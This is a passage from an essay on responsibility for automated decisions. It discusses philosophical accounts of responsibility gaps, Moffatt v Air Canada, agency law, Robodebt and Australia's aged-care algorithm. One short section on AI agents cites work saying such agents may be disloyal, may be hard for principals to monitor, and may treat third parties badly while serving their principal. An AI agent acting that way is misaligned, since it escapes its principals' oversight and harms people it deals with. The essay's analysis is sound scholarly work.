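One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns from traffic by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias doesn't think society can solve the problem by giving up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

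The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest. A bus company can't predict which of its buses will break down on a given morning, but it has a lot of control over how many do. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, though he regards this as a separate point. He also says that a statistic about how many lifts run close to their optimum doesn't help, because it guarantees nothing about a particular failure. But an agency needs this kind of statistic when choosing whether to use a system. If it knows the error rate and goes ahead, people can fairly ask it to justify the errors, even though it couldn't have predicted whom they would affect.

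Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Finch's program, because its fixed rules make its results predictable. If nobody answers for her refusal, that is because of how the agency arranged things. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) claims that any accountability gap in military AI results from deliberate or negligent institutional choice. This seems too sweeping for a system whose behaviour its own developers can't explain, but it fits Finch's agency well.

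The gap is more plausible if the agency uses a neural network trained on old claims. Even if the network stops learning before the agency installs it, nobody can work out its rules from the numbers inside it. Staff can only test it on sample cases, and they may never think to include a claimant whose condition comes and goes.

### Replies that deny the gap or welcome it

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes writers who doubt that such gaps exist, writers who accept them without much concern, and writers who find them worrying. Tigard (2020), one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, which includes attributing conduct to someone, asking for reasons and holding someone to account, and that these practices can adapt to include new kinds of machine. People can correct or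 restrict a machine that produces bad results, much as they respond to some human behaviour without deciding whether the person deserves blame.

Tigard is probably right that blame is only one of many useful responses. But Finch wants someone to explain the refusal and put it right, and correcting the program for future claimants does neither. Practices can adapt to include machines and still leave the people those machines harm with no one to question.

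Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would disrespect the family if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. So Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and is sorry. In general, Kiener holds that someone who caused a harm must answer for it if she had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

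Many people can meet this condition at once. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol's software speeds a car up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Both Carol and Dan must answer to the victims. Kiener agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others are responsible too.

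Some philosophers reject the starting point. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he doesn't think the lorry driver is answerable for the accident. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

If he is right, several people at the agency owe Finch an answer, because they all had some obligation to guard against wrong refusals. But each could truthfully explain a small part of the process and refer her to someone else. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and to someone in Finch's position it can feel much like a gap in responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an explanation when something goes wrong, and that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

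Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important, and whoever chooses carries a heavy burden. A machine could make the choice so that nobody has to carry that burden. This idea has some appeal when a doctor must decide which of two patients gets the last bed. It has much less appeal for benefits, where the painful choice is how much money to spend and on whom. People already made that choice when they set the cut-off, so a gap would mainly spare them from defending it.

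### Signing in advance

If several people share responsibility, or nobody clearly has it, one of the people involved could volunteer to accept it. The best-known proposal of this kind concerns war. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a robot could choose its own goals but couldn't suffer, punishing it would be pointless and punishing a human for its actions would be unfair. Since somebody must be responsible for what happens in war, he concluded that armies should not use such robots.

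Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that Sparrow missed an option. They argue that a general or president could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if this agreement were her only connection to it. They call this "blank check" responsibility, but they don't endorse using the robots.

Champagne and Tonkens admit that scapegoating also blames people who have no causal link to the result. But others choose a scapegoat arbitrarily, whereas the commander has a high rank, knows that the robots are unpredictable, and freely agrees to accept responsibility. If somebody forces her to sign, that person is arguably responsible instead. In exchange for accepting the risk, she gets the prestige of her office and the credit for anything the robots do well. They compare her to a ship's captain who accepts blame for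 her officers' conduct as part of the job.

The proposal would also give the commander a strong reason to test the robots first, and if nobody was willing to sign, the army should not deploy them. A cynic could object that after each atrocity and punishment, a new volunteer would come forward. Champagne and Tonkens answer that people learn from visible disasters, so volunteers should become rarer. That is plausible when the signatory faces prison, but volunteers might never run out in a benefits agency, where a wrong refusal has almost no consequences for the signatory.

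The proposal also makes signing a non-negotiable condition of high office, but requires the signatory to agree freely. A general can turn down a promotion, but a clerk who would lose her job unless she signed for the program's refusals has much less freedom, and her signature would be closer to scapegoating.

In separate work, Kiener objects that nobody can make herself blameworthy by declaration. If the commander took every reasonable care, she is not at fault for what the robots do, and it would be a mistake to blame her whatever she had signed. If she was careless, people can blame her without the signature. The law does sometimes punish people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike war crimes.

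Kiener proposes instead that people can make themselves *answerable* at will, so that they owe others an explanation, and perhaps an apology and some effort to prevent a repeat. He compares this to promising. A promise is valuable partly because it gives the recipient control over something another person owes her, including the power to release him from it. People harmed by a machine have a similar interest in somebody owing them an answer, rather than having to depend on someone's kindness.

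Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, he thinks people can take on this responsibility after the harm as well as before. But only someone involved in developing or using the system can do it, because a stranger's offer could seem irrelevant or even insulting. Answering for the harm is a much lighter burden than punishment, so an employer could reasonably make it a condition of a job.

This fits Holt's memo better than the blank check does. By signing, he can take on a duty to give Finch an explanation without pretending to be guilty of anything. He may already have had that duty because of his job, but the memo makes it definite, and she knows from it whom to ask, which matters when several people could each refer her to another.

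But Kiener means something different by answerability than Hieronymi, for whom a person answers for having settled a question. Holt can owe Finch an explanation of the refusal even though he never considered whether to refuse her. If promising to explain a refusal were enough to make it his decision, he could decide 1,000 claims without reading any of them, by signing a single sheet of paper.

There are also limits on what Holt can take responsibility for, which David Enoch discusses in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they accept it. At the other extreme, nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, even by saying they accept it. Enoch uses the term "penumbral agency" for cases in between, such as the conduct of one's young children, the actions of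 one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. People are not responsible for these things at first, but they can become responsible by taking responsibility, and they may have a moral duty to do so.

The program's refusals seem to fall within Holt's penumbra, since they come from his office and carry his name. He could not take responsibility in the same way for refusals by another country's benefits agency. The case would be harder if a supplier secretly changed the cut-off to 14. Holt could still offer to answer for the results, because his agency chose the supplier and should have been checking. But it would be odd to read his earlier memo as covering a change he had no reason to expect.

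### What has to stand behind a signature

The literature suggests three conditions for a valid acceptance, besides willingness. Matthias's account of control requires knowledge and the ability to do something about the result, and Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences. For Holt this would mean that:

- he knows what the program does with a claim, what kinds of mistake it makes and roughly how often
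- he can stop or change it
- he stands to lose something if he can't justify its results.

Suppose the program issues 40,000 refusals a year, and an audit finds that 3 per cent are wrong and that many of the 1,200 people wrongly refused have conditions that come and go. If Holt reads the audit and then signs, he can't know that Finch will be wrongly refused, but he knows that people like her will be. He has knowingly accepted that risk, and a tribunal could reasonably ask him why.

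He might instead have signed the memo on his first day, along with 30 other documents, without knowing that an audit existed. A court might still hold him to it, but he would have knowingly accepted very little. The same would be largely true if a contract let the supplier keep the error rate secret, even if he carefully read everything he was given.

Holt could also know about the mistakes but lack the power to prevent them, because only the minister can suspend the program. He could warn the minister, and he should answer for whether he did. He would mislead people if he promised to answer for the refusals themselves. Even an official who can suspend the program may have little real choice if doing so would stop everyone's payments, so the power to change the cut-off, or to send some claims to staff, is more useful.

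Lastly, Holt might sign a week before retiring, or in an agency that never acts on a tribunal's criticism. He would understand the program and could stop it, but his promise would have no consequences for him. Those consequences need not be punishment. Having to explain 1,200 wrong refusals in public, with his next appointment depending on the explanation, would probably affect him more than a fine that the agency paid for him.

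A signature is therefore evidence that the signer meant to accept responsibility, but it doesn't show that the signer met the conditions for doing so. Those conditions could be too strict if they required the signer to foresee every kind of error, because then nobody could accept responsibility for a complex system or a large staff. It seems fairer to require the knowledge that a careful person in the same position would have obtained, and to expect the signer to learn from errors as they appear.

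In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more precise account of the link between people and machines. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for it.

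Neither condition requires a person to approve each result, or even to be present. A system could fail both even with an operator pressing a button every few seconds.

If Holt signs after reading the audit, he probably meets the tracing condition. The program still fails the tracking condition, because the benefit is for people who can't manage their daily lives, and the program doesn't respond to whether Finch can manage on her bad days. Holt would have to change the form or the program, or have a person look at claims like hers, because a promise can't correct this failure.

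Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. If ministers mainly wanted to save money, a program that refuses borderline claims would track their reasons closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking of the *relevant* reasons, which rules out some bad ones, but people will disagree about which reasons are relevant. For a public benefit, the purposes in the statute are the obvious place to start.

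### When others assign the responsibility

Responsibility often falls on people who never offered to take it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system instead, by taking the blame for failures they had limited control over. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close. The operators thought it meant the valve was closed, but the valve was still open, and much of the blame fell on them.

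A 2018 case in Arizona is less clear-cut. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have braked, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the dull job of monitoring a car that usually didn't need her to intervene, and people tend to do that job badly.

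The clerk at Finch's agency would make a convenient crumple zone. If the agency told her to initial each refusal, an inquiry could easily find her initials on Finch's file and blame her, although she has no power to grant a claim. Having her sign a promise beforehand would only make it look as if she had agreed. Champagne and Tonkens avoid part of this problem by requiring the signatory to have a high rank, but the power to stop the program would be a better test.

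Courts can also hold an organisation to what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could travel and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the issue of his ticket. The answer linked to a web page which said that the airline would not reduce a fare after travel. The airline later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but still refused the refund and argued that Moffatt should have followed the link.

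The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

This result was fair, but Air Canada had to pay because it had carelessly misinformed Moffatt about what it would decide. The tribunal didn't find that the airline had decided to give him a late discount. If a court similarly ordered Finch's agency to compensate her for a careless form, the refusal could still stand.

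The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's commercial law body UNCITRAL adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. So if a shop's pricing software offers a sofa for £400 and a customer accepts, the shop can't escape the contract by pointing out that no employee chose the price. An optional provision protects the shop if it could not reasonably have expected the offer and the customer knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it, as a customer offered the sofa for £4 probably should have.

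Attribution therefore makes the shop a party to the sale, whereas Air Canada only had to compensate Moffatt for the loss. The shop is a party even if nobody there considered whether to sell that sofa at that price. The law binds the shop because customers need to rely on its offers and because it chose to sell through software. Those are good reasons to make it keep the bargain, and they would be just as good if the price were a mistake. This model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and it covers contracts, not benefit claims.

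### AI agents acting for someone

Legal scholars have recently asked how far these ideas extend to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt compares the user to a principal, the legal term for someone who acts through an agent. Human agents often know more than their principals, have some discretion, and may not be loyal, so principals usually rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly for software that acts very fast and makes choices people can't interpret. If so, as the agent becomes more useful, the principal knows less and has less power to intervene, which makes it harder for her to accept responsibility properly in advance.

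In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai point to another weakness. Computer scientists have worked hard on getting agents to do what their users want and no more, but they have given less thought to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. If her agency replaced the program with an AI agent, Finch would be such a third party, and the agent could treat her badly while serving the agency faithfully.

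Some legislators no longer rely on principals to accept responsibility voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, a Californian statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so part of Matthias's argument remains a possible defence. Removing the autonomy defence also doesn't make anything the system did the defendant's decision.

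The law of agency comes closer to doing that through *ratification*. If someone acts for a principal without authority, the principal can approve the act afterwards, and the law then generally treats it as authorised from the start. A principal who approves without knowing the material facts can usually avoid being bound. Lawyers developed the rule for human agents, and under the standard American restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument, not an agent. Public law is also more cautious about allowing unauthorised acts to be approved afterwards.

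Still, ratification involves the kind of acceptance that the memo lacks. Suppose Finch complains, and Holt reads her file, including what her doctor says about her bad days, and writes back that he has considered it and the refusal stands. He may be wrong, and he may have been too ready to agree with the program. But he has considered her claim and reached a conclusion, so she has a decision to challenge, and it dates from his letter, not the program's.

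## When a result is only a default rule being applied

As long as R. Holt has not read Dora Finch's file, the agency has only one good argument that somebody decided her claim. Whoever adopted the 12-point cut-off decided that claims below it should fail, and the program only applied that decision. Similarly, we treat a tax bill as decided even though no official reconsidered the tax rate for that taxpayer. If the argument works, the lack of a reviewer is not evidence that nobody decided Finch's claim.

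### Deciding in advance

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives this argument its best support. People weigh ordinary reasons for and against an action, but in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) Raz argues that a rule is also a reason not to act on some of those other reasons. He calls this an exclusionary reason. In one of his examples, Ann hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept or decline by midnight. She declines without working out whether it is a good one, because she has had an exhausting day and doesn't trust her own judgement.

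Raz thinks decisions have a similar effect, since someone who has made up her mind stops weighing the considerations. He compares having a rule to having decided in advance what to do. An official who asked, for each claimant, whether 12 was the right number wouldn't be following a rule.

This is why a benefit for everyone over 67 needs no fresh thought about each claimant. If a clerk refuses a man of 66 without considering how poor he is, the clerk has not overlooked anything, because the rule excludes poverty from consideration.

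But a rule excludes only some reasons. If Ann adopted a rule against making important decisions when tired, she could still decide to leave a burning house. An agency that relies on a cut-off should be able to say which reasons the cut-off excludes. It might exclude a claimant's good character or a friendly clerk's opinion, but it is less obvious that it excludes medical evidence that the form gave a misleading picture of the claimant.

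In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz adds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people concerned. They normally have good grounds to follow it if doing so helps them act on those reasons better than their own judgement would. A rule can therefore replace a fresh weighing of the reasons when somebody has already weighed them. If the people who set Finch's cut-off considered conditions that come and go, and concluded that a form was still the most reliable test they could afford, their reasoning covers her case. If such conditions never occurred to them, the cut-off still applies to her, much as an old speed limit applies to a new kind of car, but it would be an exaggeration to say that they had decided what should happen to people like her.

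### Rules that misfire

Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a sensible rule goes wrong in particular cases. A restaurant owner bans dogs because a dog has annoyed his customers. The ban keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and it lets in people who annoy the other customers far more than most dogs do. Schauer calls such a rule over-inclusive, because it covers cases that its purpose doesn't require, and under-inclusive, because it misses cases that its purpose does require. It is a rule, and not just a useful guide, because the staff apply it even when they can see that it is failing its purpose.

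Finch's refusal may be a misfire of this kind, but that doesn't show that the agency was wrong to have a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off gets 400 claims in 10,000 wrong, while hurried clerks with complete freedom would get 700 wrong and treat similar people differently. The agency could reasonably choose the cut-off, knowing that it would sometimes misfire.

Schauer also sees rules as a way of distributing power. A rule takes power away from the person who applies it and leaves it with the person who wrote it. A clerk with a rulebook keeps a little power, if only because she can complain or drag her feet, but a program has none. So when software applies a rule, nearly everything depends on how the rule was made. Three tests follow from this:

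- Who adopted the rule, and did they have the power to settle this kind of question?
- Did they mean it for cases like this one?
- May anyone depart from it when it misfires?

The refusal does badly on the test of who adopted the rule if the developers of Finch's program copied the number 12 from an older system, and much better if Holt approved the number as the agency's policy after taking medical advice. The test of what the rule was meant for doesn't require anyone to have imagined Finch herself. A designer who knew that some claimants have bad days, but left bad days off the form to keep it short, still meant the rule to cover those claimants, however harsh that was.

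Sometimes nobody should be able to depart from a rule. If the statute sets the cut-off at 12, an official who gives Finch an extra point is breaking the law. But if parliament set no cut-off and the statute requires Holt to judge how Finch manages from day to day, a binding cut-off prevents Holt from making that judgement.

### Policies and exceptions

English law forbids officials to *fetter* a discretion. They may adopt a policy on how to use it, but may not apply that policy automatically in every case.

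The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). A statute let the Board make grants towards the cost of new industrial plant, and the Board had a policy of refusing grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in about three years on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each. The Board listened to the company's case but refused the grants. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the policy was lawful. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications could develop a policy so precise that it might well be called a rule, provided the authority was always willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

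The £25 limit presumably spared the Board paperwork over trivial sums, so it was an odd reason to refuse a company that had spent millions. Schauer would probably call this a misfire. The refusal was still lawful, because officials must be open to exceptions but don't have to make any. An official could meet that standard by hearing every applicant and never changing his mind. Still, someone with power over the result has to consider what the applicant says, and a court can then examine the reply.

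Although a program can't listen in this sense, the agency using it can. Finch's agency might stay within the rule if it wrote to claimants inviting them to explain why the cut-off was unsuitable for them, and an official with the power to grant claims read the replies. This puts a heavy burden on the claimant. Finch doesn't know that she lost a point because the form had no box for her bad days, so she may not realise that mentioning them would count as saying something new.

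American law divides rules from individual judgement differently. *Heckler v Campbell* (1983) concerned Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure who had claimed federal disability benefits. Officials had to decide what work she could still do, and then whether enough jobs of that kind existed in the country. They used to settle the second question by calling an expert witness for each claimant. In 1978 the government replaced much of that testimony with a table, usually known as the grid, which gives a result for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience. A hearing officer found that Campbell could do light work, then used the grid to conclude that she was not disabled.

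The US Supreme Court approved the grid. The number of light jobs in the national economy doesn't depend on Campbell, so the agency could settle it once by rule instead of at every hearing. The Court stressed that the hearing officer still had to assess each claimant's own abilities on the evidence, and that claimants could show that the grid didn't describe them. Justice Marshall agreed that the grid was valid, but dissented in part because he thought the hearing officer had asked Campbell too little about what she could do.

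The grid was upheld because it was applied only after an official had assessed the claimant individually, and Finch's program lacks that step. A general rule might be suitable for setting how many points each kind of difficulty deserves, but not for deciding how Finch copes on a bad day. If an official had first established how she copes, as Finland's rules would require, her refusal would look much more like Campbell's. Marshall's dissent would still be relevant, since even a good table gives a poor result if nobody asks the right questions first.

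A default rule that was lawful when adopted can also become unlawful if the law changes and nobody updates the system. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes a largely automated Australian system that penalises unemployed people who miss required activities. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment, but nobody updated the system, and it went on stopping payments for over two years. Brookes' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that more than 1,000 payments were wrongly cancelled and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations "contrary to the law". Somebody had presumably adopted the original rule properly, but Parliament had since decided that these cases needed a person's judgement.

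### Silence treated as an answer

A default rule can also produce a result when the agency does nothing. Under the August 2026 NDIS rule, for example, a request for early reassessment fails if the agency does not answer within 90 days, which lawyers call a deemed refusal. A person may request early reassessment only after a significant and lasting change, either in what they can do and the support they need, or in circumstances such as work, education or who helps them at home.

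Suppose a man with a worsening illness makes a request on 1 March and hears nothing. On 30 May his request fails by default, although perhaps nobody has opened it. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that this rule saves people from having to keep applying when no decision comes. The rule also gives him a result he can appeal, so the agency can't keep him waiting indefinitely.

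This default rule does well on all three tests. Parliament adopted it, meant it for this situation, and left the agency free to avoid it by answering in time. Yet nobody has decided whether the man needs a different plan. Parliament decided only what should happen if the agency did not answer in time. So even when a rule is lawful, the argument that the rule-maker has already decided can fail if the rule-maker decided a different question from the one the applicant asked.

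A deemed refusal comes with no reasons, and the reviewer may be the first person to look at the request. The applicant also bears the consequences of the delay. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May budget forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years from the changes to the scheme. An agency under that much pressure to save loses little by answering slowly, although there is no evidence that it plans to.

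Legislators can make an authority's silence count as approval rather than refusal. In France, since 2014, two months of silence has generally counted as acceptance of a request, with a long list of exceptions. This gives authorities a reason to hurry, but they risk approving something nobody has checked. Like a deemed refusal, such an approval is not anyone's judgement of the request.

### Robodebt

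Robodebt, the best-known Australian case, applied a default rule that nobody had the power to adopt. The main account is Catherine Holmes's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

Australians on income support have to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on those earnings. Employers tell the tax office how much they paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. For years, staff at the welfare agency had compared the two sets of records and investigated some of the mismatches, often by asking employers for payslips. This was slow, and the agency left most of the mismatches alone.

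The new scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and went online in 2016. It sent people letters about the mismatches and left them to prove their earnings, sometimes from several years earlier. If they didn't respond, or simply confirmed the annual total, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

In an invented example of how a default rule goes wrong, Mara Quinn earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She claims a $500 benefit only when she has no work. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $300 in that fortnight, so she is entitled to the full $500 in each fortnight without pay, and she receives it.

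The system divides her yearly earnings of $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. That is $700 above the threshold, which would reduce her benefit by $350. The system calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and issues a demand for $4,550, although she owes nothing. All the figures from the tax office were correct, and the same calculation would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight.

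Averaging works for people with steady wages but can fail badly for those with casual or seasonal work. Many people on income support have such work, so the rule was least reliable for the people it was most likely to affect. Officials had previously used averaging mainly when other enquiries had failed. The scheme made it the normal result for anyone who didn't find their old payslips.

The Commission found that lawyers and policy staff in the department responsible for social security law had warned officials in late 2014, before the scheme started, that calculating debts from averages did not fit the legislation. The law requires income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 did not mention averaging and indicated that no change in the law was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took it to cabinet and later became prime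 minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

This makes it hard to say that ministers decided the debts in advance. They approved a scheme to recover overpayments, but their approval could not change how the statute calculated a benefit, and the papers did not show that the scheme would try to do so. Some officials knew this and deliberately chose averaging. They are therefore responsible for it in a way that someone who overlooked Finch's condition would not be, but they had no power to make it law either.

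People could in principle escape the rule by producing payslips, but some never received the letters because the agency wrote to old addresses, and others didn't understand that a correct annual figure could produce a false debt. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

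For years, review did not stop the agency from using averages to calculate debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The agency dealt with those cases and did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the point. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and other people went on receiving debts calculated in the same way. If a tribunal corrects a result but leaves the rule in place, an automated system will keep producing thousands more like it.

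In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. The same month, in a case Deanna Amato had brought in the Federal Court of Australia, it conceded that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed the money. The concession matters because the statute required somebody to be satisfied that the money was owed, and averaging could not provide a basis for that.

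According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money. In 2020 the government promised to refund about $721 million. It agreed to pay another $112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, after lawyers reopened the case using evidence from the Commission, it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

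The Commission also recommended that when an automated system makes a decision, people should have a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation, and access to the business rules and algorithms. A year after the government's response, *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* (Shorten, 2024), a statement by the minister responsible, reported that the welfare agency had carried out 25 of the 26 recommendations given to it. Those mostly concerned the agency's own conduct, and the recommendations about automation in general had still not been fully carried out when another department introduced an algorithm for older people.

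### The aged-care assessment tool

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for care that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The eight funding levels range from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* estimates that a result one level too low can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

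Until shortly before the programme began, assessors expected to make the final decision. A government guide from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), a set of internal papers, shows that the department had rewritten its manual by the end of October 2025. Under the new version, staff could override the tool only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. They were not allowed to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of home support, for example.

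According to an email of 14 October 2025 in the same papers, an official called an assessment delegate "decides" the level under the Aged Care Act. But the delegate must follow the method in the legal rules, and that method is the algorithm. So although a human formally decides every older person's level, they can only reach the algorithm's answer.

The department explained this by saying that it wanted consistent and equitable results for people with similar needs, and that money for aged care is limited. It also argued that assessors still use their clinical judgement when they fill in the tool. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, made the same point in Parliament on 9 February 2026, saying that the algorithm relied on assessors' input and did not replace it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

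Consistency is a real benefit. Without it, a woman's care can depend on which assessor visits, and when the budget is fixed, a generous assessor may leave less money for other people. But an algorithm that gives too little weight to dementia will do so consistently. And judging whether someone can climb the stairs is different from judging how much help she needs, which may depend on things the questions miss.

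The evidence behind the tool is weaker than the department's figures suggest. The department often mentions that it used data from more than 22,000 assessments, collected in a trial that began in April 2023. It hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data. Under 3 per cent of participants had completed the tool's depression scale or either of its incontinence scales, probably because few met the conditions for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. Taylor Fry's opinion took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision, and its review did not cover whether the tool was good enough to use without that person. The trial therefore gave some support for the tool's questions, but very little for the decision to stop people from correcting its result.

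Complaints soon followed. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had collected over 150 examples of wrong results. The Aged Care Guide website lists the outcomes of some requests for review: reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside about 59 per cent of the 224 results they ruled on. People with a plausible complaint are more likely to ask for review, so the share of wrong results among all applicants could be much lower.

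The department put some of the blame for the tool's wrong results on the assessors. The independent MP Monique Ryan said that the department had "missed the point" by doing so, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. An assessor who enters the wrong answers should expect some criticism, but the department had also forbidden assessors to correct a result they could see was wrong, which made them crumple zones in Elish's sense.

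In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* supported it. He published his report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises his main finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's results, even when they thought the results were clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Commission's recommendations, one on review, explanation and published rules, and the other on a body to audit automated decisions.

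Anderson criticised how the department built and ran the system. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong, and his criticism would apply even if most were correct. The department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but he replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that Anderson thought the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and might still not understand them. This weakens an otherwise strong defence. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the algorithm had a stated basis in legal rules, and its makers clearly meant it for everyone who applies for home support. But if the department didn't understand what its own rules did, it is harder to argue that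 it knowingly decided, for every future applicant, that no assessor should be able to correct a mistake.

Anderson recommended changing the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that the Senate had already voted for a bill to restore the override, and that one of its committees called for immediate legislation in November. The government has instead announced an independent review, due to report in the first half of 2027. It has also announced a new route for reviewing results in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

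In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz points out that a clear mistake is not the same as a large one, which is a reason to share Kate Chaney's worry about a fix that covers only "clearly incorrect" results. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake is obvious but may be tiny, while a total that is out by thousands can look normal until somebody checks every line. The error may be just as hard to spot when the tool places an older woman two levels too low. Level 3 is a plausible result for many people, and nobody will see that it is wrong for her without redoing the assessment.

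## What the law counts as real human involvement

The delegates in Australia's aged-care system formally decide each person's funding level, but they must adopt the algorithm's answer. The European Union has a test for arrangements like this in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much that person must do.

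### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is "based solely on automated processing", and if it has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

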